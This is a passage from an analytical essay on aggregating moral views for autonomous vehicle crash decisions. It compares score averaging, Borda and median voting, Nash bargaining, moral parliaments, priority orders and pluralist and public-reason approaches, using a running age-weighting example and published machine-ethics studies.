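Rescaling can also reverse the result. When the designer weights the clusters by population (0.65, 0.20 and 0.15), the original scores favour N by 7.3 to 6.8. The rescaled scores favour M by 0.41 to 0.37, because rescaling stretches the Western scores, which originally ran only from 4 to 10. If she chose that narrower range because less is at stake on the Western view, she should keep the original scores. If she chose it without much thought, the rescaled scores are probably safer.

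The rescaled scores also depend on which options she lists. Listing two almost identical versions of L would change every view's variance. To prevent this, MacAskill and colleagues give each option a size and split one option's size between near-duplicates, so two versions of L together count as much as one.

### Views that only rank, and views that forbid

Suppose the Southern view's supporters can say that L is better than M and M better than N, but not by how much. The designer can check whether M's exact score matters before inventing one. She sets N at 0 and L at 10 and lets M's score vary between them. M's average is then between 5.90 and 8.40, always above N's 5.40 and L's 4.25, so the ranking alone is enough to choose M. The same check on the Eastern view is a little less reassuring, because M would lose to N if its Eastern score fell below 1.

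When the missing number does matter, she can ask people who hold the Eastern view about gambles. If they are indifferent between M for certain and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of N and a 40 percent chance of L, M belongs six tenths of the way from L to N on their scale. Some people will refuse to answer, perhaps because their view is only a ranking. For such views, MacAskill and colleagues very tentatively suggest converting ranks into points by Borda counting, a voting method, and giving the points the same variance as the other views' scores.

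Suppose the designer adds the dignity view, which forbids any distinction by age, with a credence of 0.02 and reduces the other credences proportionally. The dignity view gives N a score of 0 and puts the same penalty on M and L. With the original scores, N has the highest average if the penalty exceeds 98 points. If the penalty is infinite, N has the highest average for any nonzero credence in the dignity view. If she also gave some credence to a view that puts an infinite penalty on ignoring a child's age, all three options would have infinitely bad averages and the calculation could not rank them.

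Equalising variance avoids this, because the size of a finite penalty no longer matters. N would then win only if the credence in the dignity view were above about 0.27. But the view's supporters could fairly complain that she had turned a prohibition into an ordinary preference.

If she accepts the prohibition herself, she removes M and L, just as she would where the law imposes it. If she only thinks the prohibition might be correct, removing them would be fanaticism again, because a credence of 0.02 would decide the outcome. She could instead ask its supporters whether they would ever allow an exception, for instance if ignoring age led to a thousand more deaths. Many people who speak of absolute duties would allow one at some point, a position known as threshold deontology, and she can use that point to set a large but finite penalty. No number correctly represents the view of supporters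 who would never allow an exception, so I would not assign it one and then present the result as an average that includes them.

### A working model

Language models can supply the scores. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, trained three copies of a language model on examples labelled according to utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Their method divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation over the options being compared, then adds them with equal weights. They justify the equal weights with a survey in which roughly a third of philosophers supported each approach. This treats a theory's popularity among philosophers as the credence it deserves, which is as doubtful as treating its popularity among the public that way.

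Takeshita and colleagues tested the models on everyday moral judgments that none of the three had seen in training. The separate models agreed with the human labels in 71.5 to 77.1 percent of cases, and the combination agreed in 82.3 percent. Averaging several imperfect classifiers often improves accuracy on any subject, so this clear improvement is not evidence that the combination handles moral uncertainty well. The labels also record common-sense morality, which they wanted ethical theory to be able to correct.

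Three doctoral students in philosophy compared the combined model with Delphi, an earlier system trained on common-sense judgments. They agreed with the combined model on 14 of 16 pairs of actions and with Delphi on 13, too small a difference to mean much. Two of the three thought neither system would help a non-expert deliberate, because neither gives reasons. The utilitarian model's training data was also flawed, because crowdworkers had rated only the well-being of the person in each sentence, not that of everyone affected. Takeshita and colleagues did not test moral dilemmas, so the results provide little evidence about crashes.

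They also suggest training one model for each culture and combining the outputs in the same way, but they did not build such a system. Before training, a vehicle's designers would have to exclude judgments that violate people's rights, or the average would include them. They would also have to decide whether to equalise the variances, which would give a culture that barely cares about age as much influence as one that cares a lot.

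## Voting and bargaining between moral views

A designer who doesn't want to compare the scales of different views can use less of the information in the scores. MacAskill and colleagues note that if a theory only ranks the options, any numbers in the right order represent it equally well, so the Southern scores of 0, 6 and 10 could just as well be 0, 1 and 500. If the distances between options also mean something, she can only multiply all the theory's scores by a positive number or add the same number to each without changing what they represent.

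Voting methods use only each moral view's ranking of the options. Bargaining methods also use the sizes of the gaps between a view's scores. Multiplying all of one view's scores by 5 doesn't change the result of bargaining, though it can change which option has the highest average score.

### Borda counting

In a Borda count, each view gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower. The designer multiplies each view's points by that view's credence and adds up the total for each option.

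| View | Credence | N | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.40 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Western | 0.35 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Southern | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 0.80 | 1.35 | 0.85 |

M wins because no view ranks it last. The philosopher William MacAskill recommends Borda counting because it tends to avoid options that some views find unacceptable.

But the count doesn't measure how unacceptable an option is. Suppose the designer again adds the dignity view, which forbids any distinction by age. It gives N 2 points and splits the remaining point between M and L. N then wins only if the credence in the dignity view is above about 0.27, and this threshold is the same whether the view's supporters regard an age weight as a minor fault or as a violation of human rights.

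A Borda count also depends on which options the designer happens to list. Suppose an engineer adds two near-copies of N, which ignore age in the same way but brake a little less smoothly, so that every view ranks them just below N. First place is now worth 4 points:

- N: 0.40 × 4 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.80
- M: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.55
- L: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.05

N wins, although no view favours the new versions and the rankings of N, M and L haven't changed. The new versions help N most under the Eastern view, where they rank between N and M.

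Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, give an example of the same effect. Half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Option x wins with 6 points to y's 5. If u and v, which always come directly after x, are removed, y wins with 3 points to x's 2. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that a machine with this defect could make glaringly inconsistent choices, because it would face a different set of options each time.

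Splitting one option's size among near-duplicates, as with equal variances, can correct the count. Suppose each version of N counts as a third of an option, and an option's points are the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. M then wins again, by 0.70 to 0.27. The designer still has to decide which options are near-duplicates, which is easy for two braking profiles but harder for age factors of 1.2 and 1.3.

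### The median and pairwise votes

The three options lie on a line from no age weight to a large one, so the designer can look for the middle of the views' favourites. N is the favourite of the Eastern view, with 0.40 of the credence. Adding the Western view's favourite, M, brings the total to 0.75, which passes one half, so M is the median. (This is the median of the favourite settings, not of the scores that each option receives.)

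M also wins every pairwise vote. It beats N by 0.60 to 0.40, because the Western and Southern views both prefer it, and it beats L by 0.75 to 0.25. Adding near-copies of N does not change the result, because M beats each of them by the same margin.

The median is also harder to manipulate by exaggeration if representatives of the views report their favourite factors. The weighted average of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 is 1.22, just below the tipping point of 1.25 on the narrow street. If the Southern representatives claimed to want 1.8, the average would rise to 1.27 and the vehicle would steer towards the man. The median would stay at 1.2 for any claim above 1.2.

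The median and the pairwise votes agree because the options lie on a single line and rank lower under each view the further they are from that view's top option in either direction. Under these conditions, the median of the views' top options can't lose a pairwise vote. But vehicles have more than one setting. Suppose the designer compares three packages that each combine an age factor with a discount on the risk to people who broke a traffic rule (the numbers are again illustrative).

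| Package | Age factor | Discount | Eastern | Western | Southern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 20% | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Q | 1.2 | None | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| R | 1.6 | 10% | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

These rankings are reasonable. On the Eastern view, only age matters here, and a low factor is better. On the Western view, only the discount matters, and it is better not to have one. On the Southern view, a high factor and a discount are both desirable, and the 20 percent discount matters more than the small step from 1.0 to 1.2.

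P beats Q by 0.65 to 0.35, Q beats R by 0.75 to 0.25, and R beats P by 0.60 to 0.40. Whichever package the designer installs, a majority prefers another one. Q wins a Borda count, with 1.10 points to 1.05 for P. If she instead disregards the narrowest of the three majorities, R's win over P, then P wins. Both are sensible ways to break the cycle, so the rankings alone don't determine which package she should install.

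### A parliament built from survey answers

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried Borda voting on data from the Moral Machine. They used the answers of 51,122 respondents who had completed all 13 dilemmas, and turned six ethical principles into rules that a program can check:

- **Sentient utilitarianism:** save the most lives, including animals.
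- **Classical utilitarianism:** save the most human lives.
- **Hedonistic utilitarianism:** save the most years of human life.
- **Agent-centred deontology:** sacrifice the car's passengers before pedestrians.
- **Patient-centred deontology:** do the same, and otherwise don't swerve.
- **Contractarian deontology:** save pedestrians who are crossing legally.

Kuilman and colleagues calculated the share of each respondent's choices that clearly fitted each of six principles. They averaged these shares over all respondents and filled a parliament of 100 delegates in proportion. In each dilemma, a delegate gave an outcome 1, 0 or −1 points, with 0 when the delegate's principle favoured neither side. The researchers compared this method with a majority vote and with following the largest group of delegates, and counted how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. They repeated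 the comparison with a separate parliament for each respondent.

Borda voting appeared to do well on average, but the number of principles respected or violated varied a lot between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about 1. Kuilman and colleagues thought it would be misleading to ask whether Borda was significantly better.

Their caution seems right, partly because the dilemmas had only two outcomes. Borda counting differs most from other methods when many views rank a middle option, such as M, second. With two outcomes there is no middle option, and Kuilman and colleagues expected Borda and majority voting to give similar results except where a principle was neutral. Their measure of success is also a problem. Three of the six principles are versions of utilitarianism, so saving a larger group of people will often count as respecting three principles at once.

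Kuilman and colleagues warn mainly about how a designer formulates the principles. To count years of life, they assumed that children are 10, adults 35 and seniors 60, and that everyone lives to 85. Saving a child is then worth 75 years and saving a senior 25, so one child counts as much as three seniors. Had they assumed that seniors are 75, one child would have counted as much as seven and a half. No voting method can correct such an assumption, because it has already determined how the delegates vote. Virtue ethics has no delegates because they found no good way to formalise it, so people who think in those terms go unrepresented.

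A machine can also learn the wrong version of a principle. If its training data lacked counterexamples, it might treat everyone who is halfway across a crosswalk as crossing legally, and then protect people because they are standing in the middle of the road. Kuilman and colleagues conclude that choosing between voting systems is premature while these problems remain unsolved.

### Models of 1.3 million voters

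Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a vehicle facing a crash to take every respondent's opinion into account. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine. For each visitor, they estimated a weight for each of 23 features, such as the number of girls in a group or whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. A visitor's score for an outcome is the weighted sum of its features, plus random noise because people don't always answer consistently. Counting 1.3 million votes would take too long in an emergency, so they averaged the visitors' weights in advance. The vehicle would use this average only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do.

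Under this model, any voting rule that treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose because voters ranked it higher, will provably select the option with the highest average score or include it in a tie, so the choice among such rules makes no difference. Near-copies of an option also cause no trouble.

That is mathematically neat, but it works because the disagreement is removed before the vote, when each ballot becomes a noisy copy of the same average voter's ranking. Despite its name, the voting-based system averages scores, so it still has to put people's scores on a common scale. It does this by treating the noise as the same size for everyone. A visitor who answers consistently therefore gets larger weights, and so more influence, than an erratic one, even if they don't care more about the outcome.

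The averaging step changes few decisions. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the average voter's choice matched a Borda count over a sample of the individual models 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten.

It is less clear that the individual models describe the visitors well. In a simulation of voters with known weights, 30 answers per voter gave the right winner in 84.3 percent of cases and 100 answers in 92.4 percent. The real visitors gave about 14 each. Noothigattu and colleagues believe that much of the resulting error cancels out when the models are averaged, and later work improved the predictions by assuming that different people's weights are related. Some of the same researchers also used the approach with a food charity in Pittsburgh, whose staff, volunteers, donors and recipients helped decide where donations should go. Many of these people answered up to 100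 questions, and their models predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy. A regulator might learn more from a few hundred well-informed people who answer that many questions than from a million casual visitors.

### What averaging does to minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine this kind of averaging in a simple case with two groups, whose members all agree with one another. They treat each group's weights as an arrow, with all arrows the same length. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The averaged arrow lies somewhere between them, and the minority wins the following share of the disputed cases:

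minority's share = angle between average and majority / angle between minority and majority

For a minority of 25 percent, the formula gives these results.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs of outcomes in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 23% |
| 90° | 50% | 20% |
| 120° | 67% | 16% |
| 150° | 83% | 9% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall is largest when the groups disagree most. If the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's arrow mostly shortens the majority's and hardly changes its direction.

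The result is worse for the minority if people report their weights strategically. Suppose three quarters of the population care only about the number of lives, and one quarter only about protecting the young. If everyone is honest, the average gives some weight to youth. But the majority can pretend to favour older people by reporting a weight of −1/3 on youth. The average weight on youth is then 0.75 × (−1/3) + 0.25 × 1 = 0, and the majority gets the policy it wanted. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups reach an equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own report. If the groups are close in size and nearly opposed, no equilibrium exists, and at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

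Strategic voting is a problem only when people know how their answers will be used. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, but carmakers and pedestrians' associations would have plenty of reason to do so in a public consultation. A designer working through her own moral uncertainty doesn't have this problem, because no one is exaggerating the Southern view to influence her. But averaging the views would still give the minority less than its share, even without exaggeration.

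When the median of each weight is taken separately, no single person can gain by exaggerating. In this two-group case, though, the majority's weights are always the median, so the minority never wins a dispute even if everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues also consider choosing one person at random and following that person's preferences. Nobody then gains by lying, and the minority gets its way with a probability equal to its share of the population. Economists have called this method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone but the person selected. Regulators seem very unlikely to approve it for cars.

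### Delegates who negotiate

A lottery of this kind can still be useful as a threat. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) favour "proportional chances voting" for their parliament of moral theories, in which an option with 40 percent of the votes has a 40 percent chance of winning. Under this rule, a group with 51 percent of the seats can't ignore the others, so it has a reason to negotiate that it would lack under majority rule. If the designer gave the Eastern view its population weight of 0.65, for instance, N would win every pairwise vote and the Borda count.

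John Nash's theory of bargaining is one way to predict what such delegates would agree on, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have applied it to moral uncertainty. The theory starts from a fallback, the outcome if the talks fail. For each possible agreement, the designer calculates how much each view gains over its fallback and multiplies the gains together. The agreement with the largest product wins. Making the Southern scores five times as large would multiply every product by five, so the same agreement would still win.

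Suppose first that each view's fallback is its own worst option, which scores 0 for the Eastern view, 4 for the Western and 0 for the Southern.

| Option | Eastern gain | Western gain | Southern gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 6 | 6 | 6 | 216 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Only M gives all three views a gain, so the delegates agree on M. Weighting the gains by credence wouldn't change this, because the product of the gains would still be zero for N and L.

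This fallback is somewhat artificial, since the three worst options can't all happen at once. In a parliament with proportional chances, if talks failed, each delegate would vote for their own favourite, producing a lottery with a 0.40 chance of N, 0.35 of M and 0.25 of L. The Eastern delegates' expected score from this lottery is 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.25 × 0 = 6.1. M would give them only 6.0, so they reject it, even though M wins under every other method so far that uses these credences and the original three options.

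The delegates can still reach a deal by agreeing on their own lottery, which selects N with probability p and M otherwise. The Eastern delegates then expect 6 + 4p, which exceeds their fallback of 6.1 if p is above 0.025. The Southern delegates expect 6 − 6p, which exceeds their fallback of 4.6 if p is below about 0.233. The Western delegates do better than their fallback for any p in that range. Nash's method selects a p of about 0.12, or 0.14 if the designer weights the gains by credence.

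| Delegates | Fallback lottery | M for certain | 12% N, 88% M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 6.10 | 6.00 | 6.48 |
| Western | 6.35 | 10.00 | 9.28 |
| Southern | 4.60 | 6.00 | 5.28 |

A manufacturer could carry out this deal by installing N in 12 percent of its cars. Two identical cars would then sometimes treat the same child and the same man differently, and Dignum's objection that nobody is accountable for a random choice would apply. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the moral parliament in 2009, suggested a way to avoid the randomness. The delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, but the option with the most votes always wins. Here they would agree to cast 88 votes for M and 12 for N, and the designer would install M. The Eastern delegates would get the 6.0 they had refused. That may not matter if the designer has only imagined them, but real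 representatives of a country would have good reason to feel cheated.

A better deal might involve other settings. The Eastern delegates could accept M if the other delegates conceded the discount for people who broke a traffic rule, which may matter less to those other delegates. Delegates can make such trades when they bargain over whole packages, but not when they vote on each setting separately.

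The fallback strongly affects the outcome, and neither Nash's formula nor the credences determine which fallback to use. In talks between real governments, the fallback might be that each country keeps its own setting.

### Voting in simulated trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied some of these ideas to reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results. Each moral theory supplied its own rewards. They ran their experiments in four small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley moves one square at a time towards X people, and the program can let it continue, reach a switch that diverts it, or, in some versions, push a large man onto the track.

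The researchers mainly compared two methods, Nash voting and Variance-Sarsa. In Nash voting, an agent representing each theory strategically casts votes from a limited budget. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, not Nash's bargaining formula. Variance-Sarsa adds up the theories' scores after equalising their variances. Lehman and Ecoffet summarised the results in a conference presentation.

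| Property | Nash voting | Variance-Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to higher stakes | No | Yes |
| Can choose a compromise | No | Yes |
| Ignores irrelevant options | Yes | No |

In the test of compromise, the program could let the trolley hit a large number of people, divert it towards two people, or push the man, killing only him. Diverting the trolley is a compromise between a utilitarian view, which favours pushing, and a view that forbids using a person in this way. Nash voting never chose it, as the technology news site VentureBeat reported. In the running example, a method with this weakness might choose N or L but never M. Nash voting also failed to give the utilitarian view more consideration as X grew. Variance-Sarsa could find the compromise, but adding an option that it would never choose could change its decision, much as the near-copies of N changed the Borda count.

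Ecoffet and Lehman also found a problem that arises only when a machine makes several decisions in a row. Q-learning, a common training method, calculates each theory's scores as if that theory will control all later decisions. A utilitarian score for walking towards the large man would include the benefit of pushing him, even if the other theories would then outvote the push. The same problem applies to vehicles. A planner chooses a new path many times a second, so the value of moving left now depends on which views will prevail a moment later.

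Lehman and Ecoffet argue from Arrow's theorem that some trade-off between the three properties is inevitable. The theorem shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. It covers methods that use rankings alone, so it doesn't directly apply to Variance-Sarsa, which uses scores. Lehman and Ecoffet's experiments still show that a method can look reasonable in theory but never choose a compromise in practice.

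Later research has more often used larger datasets than more realistic driving scenarios. Kuilman and colleagues' parliament is one example. In 2026, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* applied approval voting to its models of countries. In approval voting, a voter can support any number of options. Each modelled country approved the 20, 30 or 40 percent of policies that best fitted its estimated weights. The choice of cut-off can change the winner. In the running example, N wins with 0.40 if each view approves only its favourite. If each approves its top two, M wins with the support of all three views, and L comes second with 0.60.

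## Designs that keep several values in view

With the designer's original scores, M beat N by 7.40 to 5.40, and a value pluralist may ask what the two-point difference measures. Safety, equality, responsibility for danger and respect for age could all matter on the narrow street even if no single unit measures all four. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) traces this view to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued in 1958 that values such as liberty, equality and loyalty are objective, often conflict, and have no common metric. Philosophers call values without a common metric incommensurable.

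On this view, moral uncertainty is also the wrong name for the designer's difficulty. Yaacov thinks the conflict is part of morality itself, so it would remain even if designers knew which moral theory was correct.

A simple test distinguishes incommensurable options from equally good ones. Suppose the designer judges that neither N nor L is better. If they were equal, a small improvement to N, such as one fewer injury a year across the fleet, would make N better. If she still can't rank them after that improvement, they were not equal. No pair of scores can represent that judgment, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

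### The vehicle still has to act

Defenders of averaging reply that the vehicle must take one path or the other, so its choice implies a ranking whatever the designer believes. If a car takes path A on the narrow street, its choice implies that the child's risk counts for no more than 1.25 times the man's. An observer who saw the car's choices on enough streets could work out the factor almost exactly.

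This reply is strong as an argument for consistency. Suppose a car meets a child and an older man on each of two streets in the same city, and uses a different age factor on each street.

| Street | Risk to child on path A | Risk to man on path B | Age factor | Path taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0040 | 0.0060 | 1.6 | B |
| Second | 0.0050 | 0.0055 | 1.0 | A |

Over the two streets, the children bear a risk of 0.005 and the men a risk of 0.006. Both groups would have been safer if the car had made the opposite choice on each street, with risks of 0.004 for the children and 0.0055 for the men. So even a designer who rejects common measures has a good reason to use one factor consistently, at least among people who share the same roads.

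But the reply doesn't show that the values have a common measure. Someone who gives up music for medicine has ranked two careers without finding that medicine has more of some quantity that both share. A factor of 1.2 is likewise a choice, and a reasonable person could have chosen 1.1. Queloz (2025), writing about language models, argues that people must play a larger part in practical thought where values don't form a tidy system. In the vehicle's case, then, somebody has to choose the factor and answer for it, and a designer who presents the average as a measurement hides that choice.

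### What pluralists ask of a designer

A designer can work with several values without accepting Berlin's claim about what values are. Adam Henschke and Chirag Arora take this approach in *Pluralism and the Design of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). According to the University of Twente's *UT philosophers Adam Henschke and Chirag Arora publish new article*, they defend moral epistemic pluralism against both relativists and monists, and distinguish it from metaphysical pluralism. They hold that people design complicated social technologies best when they acknowledge diverse values.

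Henschke and Arora ask the designer to examine both each vehicle and the system that all the vehicles form. A single car that avoids the road past a school seems considerate. If ten thousand cars do the same, they may fill the next street, where other children live. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this problem.

Saul Smilansky, who wrote the chapter *Autonomous Vehicles and Normative Pluralism* (2022), is a pluralist about decisions as well as values. According to Yaacov's account of his wider work, Smilansky holds that several conflicting decisions can each be morally reasonable, as long as they are not immoral or arbitrary. Smilansky also accepts solutions that blend conflicting values. A designer who agreed with him could stop looking for the one correct age factor. She would need to show that her setting is neither immoral nor arbitrary, and she could regard a competitor's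 different setting as equally acceptable.

Yaacov goes further and sketches a machine that would reason in this way, using language models to compare arguments in ordinary language. A universal layer sets a moral threshold that excludes certain arguments and outcomes everywhere, and a local layer learns how a community weighs the remaining considerations. Under this framework, a country could put merit before equality, for example, but could not discriminate against a religious minority. The threshold also excludes some conclusions of respected theories, such as refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million.

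Yaacov uses numbers, called credences, to represent how much each consideration should contribute, and says that a choice can be "a decision on points". He objects to systems that merge scores using weights learned in advance because they may be scoring a wrong interpretation of the situation. His machine would first try to satisfy every claim, then to find a compromise, then to find compensation that fully makes up for a loss. It would weigh the reasons against one another only if all three failed.

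On the narrow street, the best way to satisfy both claims may be to slow down a few seconds earlier, beside the parked vans, so that the car less often has to choose between a child and an older man. Under Yaacov's framework, a designer should therefore look for better options before ranking the ones she has.

Such reasoning is too slow for an emergency, so the deliberating system would train a faster model to imitate its decisions. The reasons for the fast model's decisions could not be read from the model itself, so the slower system would reconstruct them afterwards. Investigators should be wary of these explanations, because a good reason for steering left may not be what caused the fast model to do so. The framework is still only a design, and Yaacov leaves open how the system would determine that it has considered enough.

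### Limits with free choice inside them

Yaacov's threshold has a simple counterpart in traffic. In Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. A car can avoid the turn by driving round the block, but this makes the trip longer. The risk of each turn is negligible, but it adds up across a fleet. If one turn in 20 million causes a serious injury and the fleet makes 100 million turns a year (illustrative figures), the designer should expect five serious injuries a year.

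Himmelreich suggests letting passengers set at least some of the driving parameters. A regulator could fix the highest risk that a turn may impose on other people and let passengers choose a quicker or more cautious style within that limit. Nobody would then need to specify, for each trip, how many minutes are worth one injury.

The risk limit still trades mobility against safety, because a limit of zero would keep every car parked. The design concentrates the hardest comparison in one public decision. The regulator also needs a limit for the whole fleet, since each turn could be permissible while the total risk over a year was too high. A passenger's freedom to choose a quicker driving style is easiest to defend when the passenger bears the risk, but people in oncoming cars share that risk without having chosen it.

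### Priority orders

A designer can avoid exchange rates by ranking moral views. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, do this with a Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process. An ordinary Markov decision process models a sequence of choices in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities, and a program looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. The multi-moral version uses a separate kind of judgment for each theory, which could be total harm for a utilitarian theory and only whether the car broke the law for a theory of duties. The people who must approve the system rank the theories and may give several the same rank.

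The program then evaluates each policy in hindsight, from each possible outcome. A theory yields a complaint against a policy if another policy could have led to a better outcome and was also the better choice given what was known beforehand, so bad luck alone is not grounds for a complaint. A higher-ranked theory blocks the complaint if it rates the challenged policy above the alternative.

Suppose one theory counts all collisions equally and another counts only collisions with a child. If the first ranks higher, the car takes path A on the narrow street, because the risk of a collision is 1 percent there and 1.25 percent on path B. If the second ranks higher, the car takes path B, where it is less likely to hit a child. As in a rulebook, the lower-ranked theory affects the choice only when the higher-ranked one rates the options equally.

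When the two theories rank equally, both complaints stand, and the program chooses the policy with the lower "non-acceptability". Kolker and colleagues describe this as the probability of reaching an outcome that leads to a complaint. The probability is 0.01 for path A and 0.0125 for path B, so the car steers towards the child.

But their formula also counts the complaints against each outcome. There are two complaints against hitting the child on path A, because she would have been safe on path B whether or not the car hit the man. There is only one against hitting the man on path B, from the outcome in which path A harms nobody. Path A now scores 0.02 and path B still scores 0.0125, so the car steers towards the man. When two views tie, the designer therefore ends up using the kind of common score she wanted to avoid, and her way of counting complaints decides the path.

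Before comparing policies, the planner also discards any whose expected non-moral cost exceeds a set limit. Without this limit, the car might give way to everyone and never leave the junction. Kolker and colleagues tested the method on a scenario in which a diabetic must decide whether to steal a neighbour's insulin, but not on driving.

### Detecting conflicts and recording what was lost

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, want developers to find value conflicts before the car meets them. They define a value conflict as a situation in which every available option compromises some relevant value. To model one, they add an imaginary second agent whose goals represent the car's moral and social obligations. This agent can't stop the car, so the car can always disregard it. The developer has to decide how often the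 car may do so and still count as upholding its values.

They illustrate the method with cyclists who feel intimidated when cars pass too closely. Developers start with a rough model that gives little weight to comfort. A program searches for situations where the car obeys the law but still makes the cyclist uncomfortable. The developers show these situations to cyclists while varying the light or the road surface, and may learn that splashing water and noise matter too. They then correct the model and search again.

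The results help to define when the car may decide for itself and which priorities it should follow when it does. The researchers' own summary, AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), says that safety might always come before comfort, whereas punctuality and saving energy may sometimes be incomparable. In that case the car can ask its passenger or the fleet operator. Asking works well for choosing a route, but not in the summary's other example, in which a dog runs into the road and the car can swerve towards an oncoming car, hit the roadside barrier, or injure the dog. The summary treats the first two options as risks to property alone, which seems optimistic if there are people in the cars.

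Rakow and colleagues would log the car's states and interactions so that people could report bad behaviour and analysts could look for the conflict behind it. A pluralist has reason to log the value the car gave up too. Yaacov, following the philosopher Daniel Statman, points out that overridden claims remain and may create new duties, such as an apology or compensation. If the car hits the dog to protect people, the log could prompt the operator to find the owner and pay the vet.

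Such a record could also expose a pattern that no single decision reveals. If the car faced 10,000 conflicts between punctuality and a cyclist's comfort and chose punctuality every time, its maker could hardly claim to be balancing the two. Simple quotas would not solve this. Rakow and colleagues mention a rule that puts environmental concerns before efficiency for more than half the distance travelled, but a car might meet that target on empty roads, where it gives up no efficiency by doing so. The record also can't help the car make a decision, because it is only available afterwards.

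### Agreement for different reasons

People who weigh values differently can sometimes accept the same rule. For example, they might all accept that a car overtaking a cyclist should leave more room, even at a higher risk of scraping an object on the other side. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that researchers have neglected routine conflicts like this one, which have no clearly best action.

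*Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (Brändle and Schmidt, 2021) gives two reasons for such a rule. The cyclist would suffer the worse injury, so the rule reduces harm. The car's user also brings the speed and mass that make the situation dangerous, so it would be unfair for the cyclist to bear most of the risk. People who accept only one of these reasons can still support the rule, without weighing harm against fairness.

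The agreement holds only while both reasons support the same action. A motorcyclist is nearly as exposed as a cyclist but has a faster, heavier vehicle. Someone concerned with injuries would extend the rule to motorcycles, while someone concerned with fairness might not. Designers who rely on this kind of agreement should look for cases where the two reasons support different actions.

### Reasons that everyone can accept

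Brändle and Schmidt take the idea of such an agreement from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who called it an overlapping consensus. Rawls meant it as an answer to reasonable pluralism, the fact that free people who reason well still arrive at incompatible religions, philosophies and moral theories. Autonomous vehicles impose risks on all of these people. If regulators allowed only cars programmed on utilitarian principles, a follower of Kant might feel unable to use them and could gradually lose access to transport. Brändle and Schmidt think nobody could justify that exclusion to him by appealing to a doctrine he reasonably rejects.

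Himmelreich distinguishes the moral question of whether eating meat is wrong from the political question of how a society should regulate it. Even if everyone agreed that eating meat was wrong, a private company might have no right to forbid it. Similarly, a manufacturer could find the correct age factor and still lack the authority to impose it on pedestrians. Himmelreich wants companies to open decisions that affect people's safety to government regulation, public deliberation or the participation of those affected.

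In an earlier article, Himmelreich called autonomous vehicles "primarily a political problem, not a moral one". The philosopher Geoff Keeling objected that a collective decision can itself be immoral. Brändle and Schmidt accept part of each position. They would gather the moral commitments relevant to driving that all reasonable citizens already share, revise them where they conflict, and adopt the most plausible system that results. Existing law and surveys such as the Moral Machine can supply some evidence of which commitments are shared.

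They give two main reasons for this demanding procedure. The first is stability. A bargain may collapse when the balance of power shifts, but people have their own reasons to keep a rule that fits their sense of justice. The second is that citizens remain politically free if they can see the rule as one they would have adopted on reflection.

Applied to the age settings, this approach gives N an advantage that the averages don't show. Most supporters of M value equal protection, even if they think a child's longer future outweighs it here, while supporters of the dignity view don't accept a longer future as any reason to treat people differently. But the advantage isn't decisive, because supporters of M can fairly ask why equality should prevail when the child has more to lose.

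If a society agrees on too little to settle such questions, Brändle and Schmidt suggest holding autonomous vehicles to roughly the same rules as human drivers. They admit this stopgap is hard to program, because traffic law relies on vague human abilities such as anticipating danger. It also leaves open how to treat age. In some cases, the disagreement might justify refusing to license the vehicles.

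### Is this starting point Western?

Brändle and Schmidt confine their argument to liberal democracies, which invites the objection that it assumes what it should prove. Their argument treats each citizen as an independent judge of common rules and asks people to leave their deepest convictions out of the justification. This excludes from the start the view, whether held in Riyadh or in Texas, that road law should follow religious teaching. A manufacturer that used this method worldwide would be exporting one political tradition while presenting it as neutral.

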